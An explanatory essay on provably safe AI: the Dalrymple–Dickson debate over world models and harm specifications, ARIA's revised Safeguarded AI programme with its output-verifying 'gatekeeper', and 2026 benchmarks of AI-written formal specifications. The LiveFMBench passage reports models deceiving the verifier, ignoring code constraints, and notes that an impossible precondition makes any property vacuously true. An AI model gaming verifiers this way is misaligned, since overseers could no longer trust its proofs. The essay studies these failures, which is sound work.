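Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone. They propose to infer these facts from observations and to allow cautiously for what remains unknown. Dickson objects that the problem deserves more than a footnote, since collecting the data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling.

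Cautious limits can replace a lot of data. The proof about the pond needs only upper limits on the starting concentration and on what other sources add, not a map of the water. But limits that are too cautious can rule out useful actions. If the engineers knew only that other sources add between 0 and 2 mg/L per hour, the worst case would be 8 + u + 2, and the proof would succeed only with u = 0. The factory couldn't release anything, even if the other sources almost never add more than 0.4. For DNA, an equally cautious rule might reject every sequence whose effects are unknown, including those that researchers need for new medicines.

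### Harms without an agreed definition

Some harms are difficult to define even with a perfect model and complete data. Dickson's example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developers can't know whether a user will post its answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Manipulation is also difficult to define because people disagree about what separates it from ordinary persuasion.

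Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is a vague concept with disputed borderline cases. They suggest three ways to deal with this.

The first approach is to choose narrow domains. A self-driving car can have rules about collisions without a general theory of harm. This works for many useful machines, but it doesn't help with a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

Developers can also use several specifications at once. If experts disagree about whether the pond's limit should be 6, 8 or 10 mg/L, the engineers can require a proof for all three, which means proving that the level stays within 6. For misinformation, this would help only if at least one definition covered the out-of-context photograph.

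Finally, AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates differ. An AI system might ask the engineers a question they had never considered, such as whether 8 mg/L is acceptable during the spawning season, but the engineers would still have to answer it.

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but doubts that it will soon help enough with models and specifications. Experts have worked on the underlying science for decades, so adding many expert-level AI systems may not be enough, and help from more powerful systems may come too late.

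### The ARIA programme after its change of aims

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to the programme's web page, Nora Ammann, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since taken over, and Dalrymple is now technical advisor.

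ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. The program that limits the valve at the pond is a very simple gatekeeper.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, says these aims have changed because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train AI models for this work and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of the planned capabilities to arrive soon anyway.

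The first application is now cybersecurity, where the world model consists mostly of software. One precedent is seL4, a formally verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Dickson also considers verified code worthwhile, so the programme has moved towards an area where the critics and the proponents agree. The proponents still hope to extend it later to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems.

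The 2026 plan contains goals for specifications but no finished results. ARIA wants a common language in which people can, for example, set a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. For the pond, this would mean comparing the expected fish deaths with those expected if the factory released no waste.

The plan also calls for tools that help people express what they want and find hidden assumptions in a specification. Ammann argues that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully. Other open questions are how people affected by a system can help set its acceptable risks, and how an outsider can tell that a proof applies to the system in use. Dickson had raised the second question for DNA synthesis machines. The programme ends in late 2027.

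### How well AI systems write specifications

Two studies from 2026 test AI-written specifications for ordinary programs. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 164 small programming problems. Each problem came with an English description and a correct program, and the models had to write a specification in the formal language Rocq.

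One problem asks for a function that sorts every third item in a list and leaves the others in place. For the list 5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2, the correct output is 2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5. A specification that doesn't require the other items to stay in place would also accept 2, 3, 6, 4, 8, 9, 5. The researchers therefore tested each specification on correct outputs, on average 756 per problem, and on ten wrong ones. A specification passed if a language model proved that it accepts every correct output and failed to prove that it accepts any wrong one.

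The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 of the 164 problems (28%), and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed on two (1%). But a correct specification could still fail the test if the proof failed. Even when experts had written and reviewed the specifications by hand, the best model at writing proofs could confirm all the correct outputs for only 50 of them (30%). The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs as well as the quality of the specifications. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

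*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 630 C programs. Each program already contained a property to prove, and the models had to add the supporting statements that a verifier needs. Some models deceived the verifier or ignored constraints in the code, and excluding these cases lowered the measured accuracy by about 20%. In principle, a model can also make any property vacuously true by adding an impossible precondition.

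*LiveFMBench* doesn't measure whether a specification matches what its authors wanted, because someone had chosen the property beforehand. Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring this, since their test cases represent the intended behaviour. Engineers could similarly test the pond's limit against records of concentrations at which fish survived or died. For misinformation, people would first have to agree on which answers to list as wrong.
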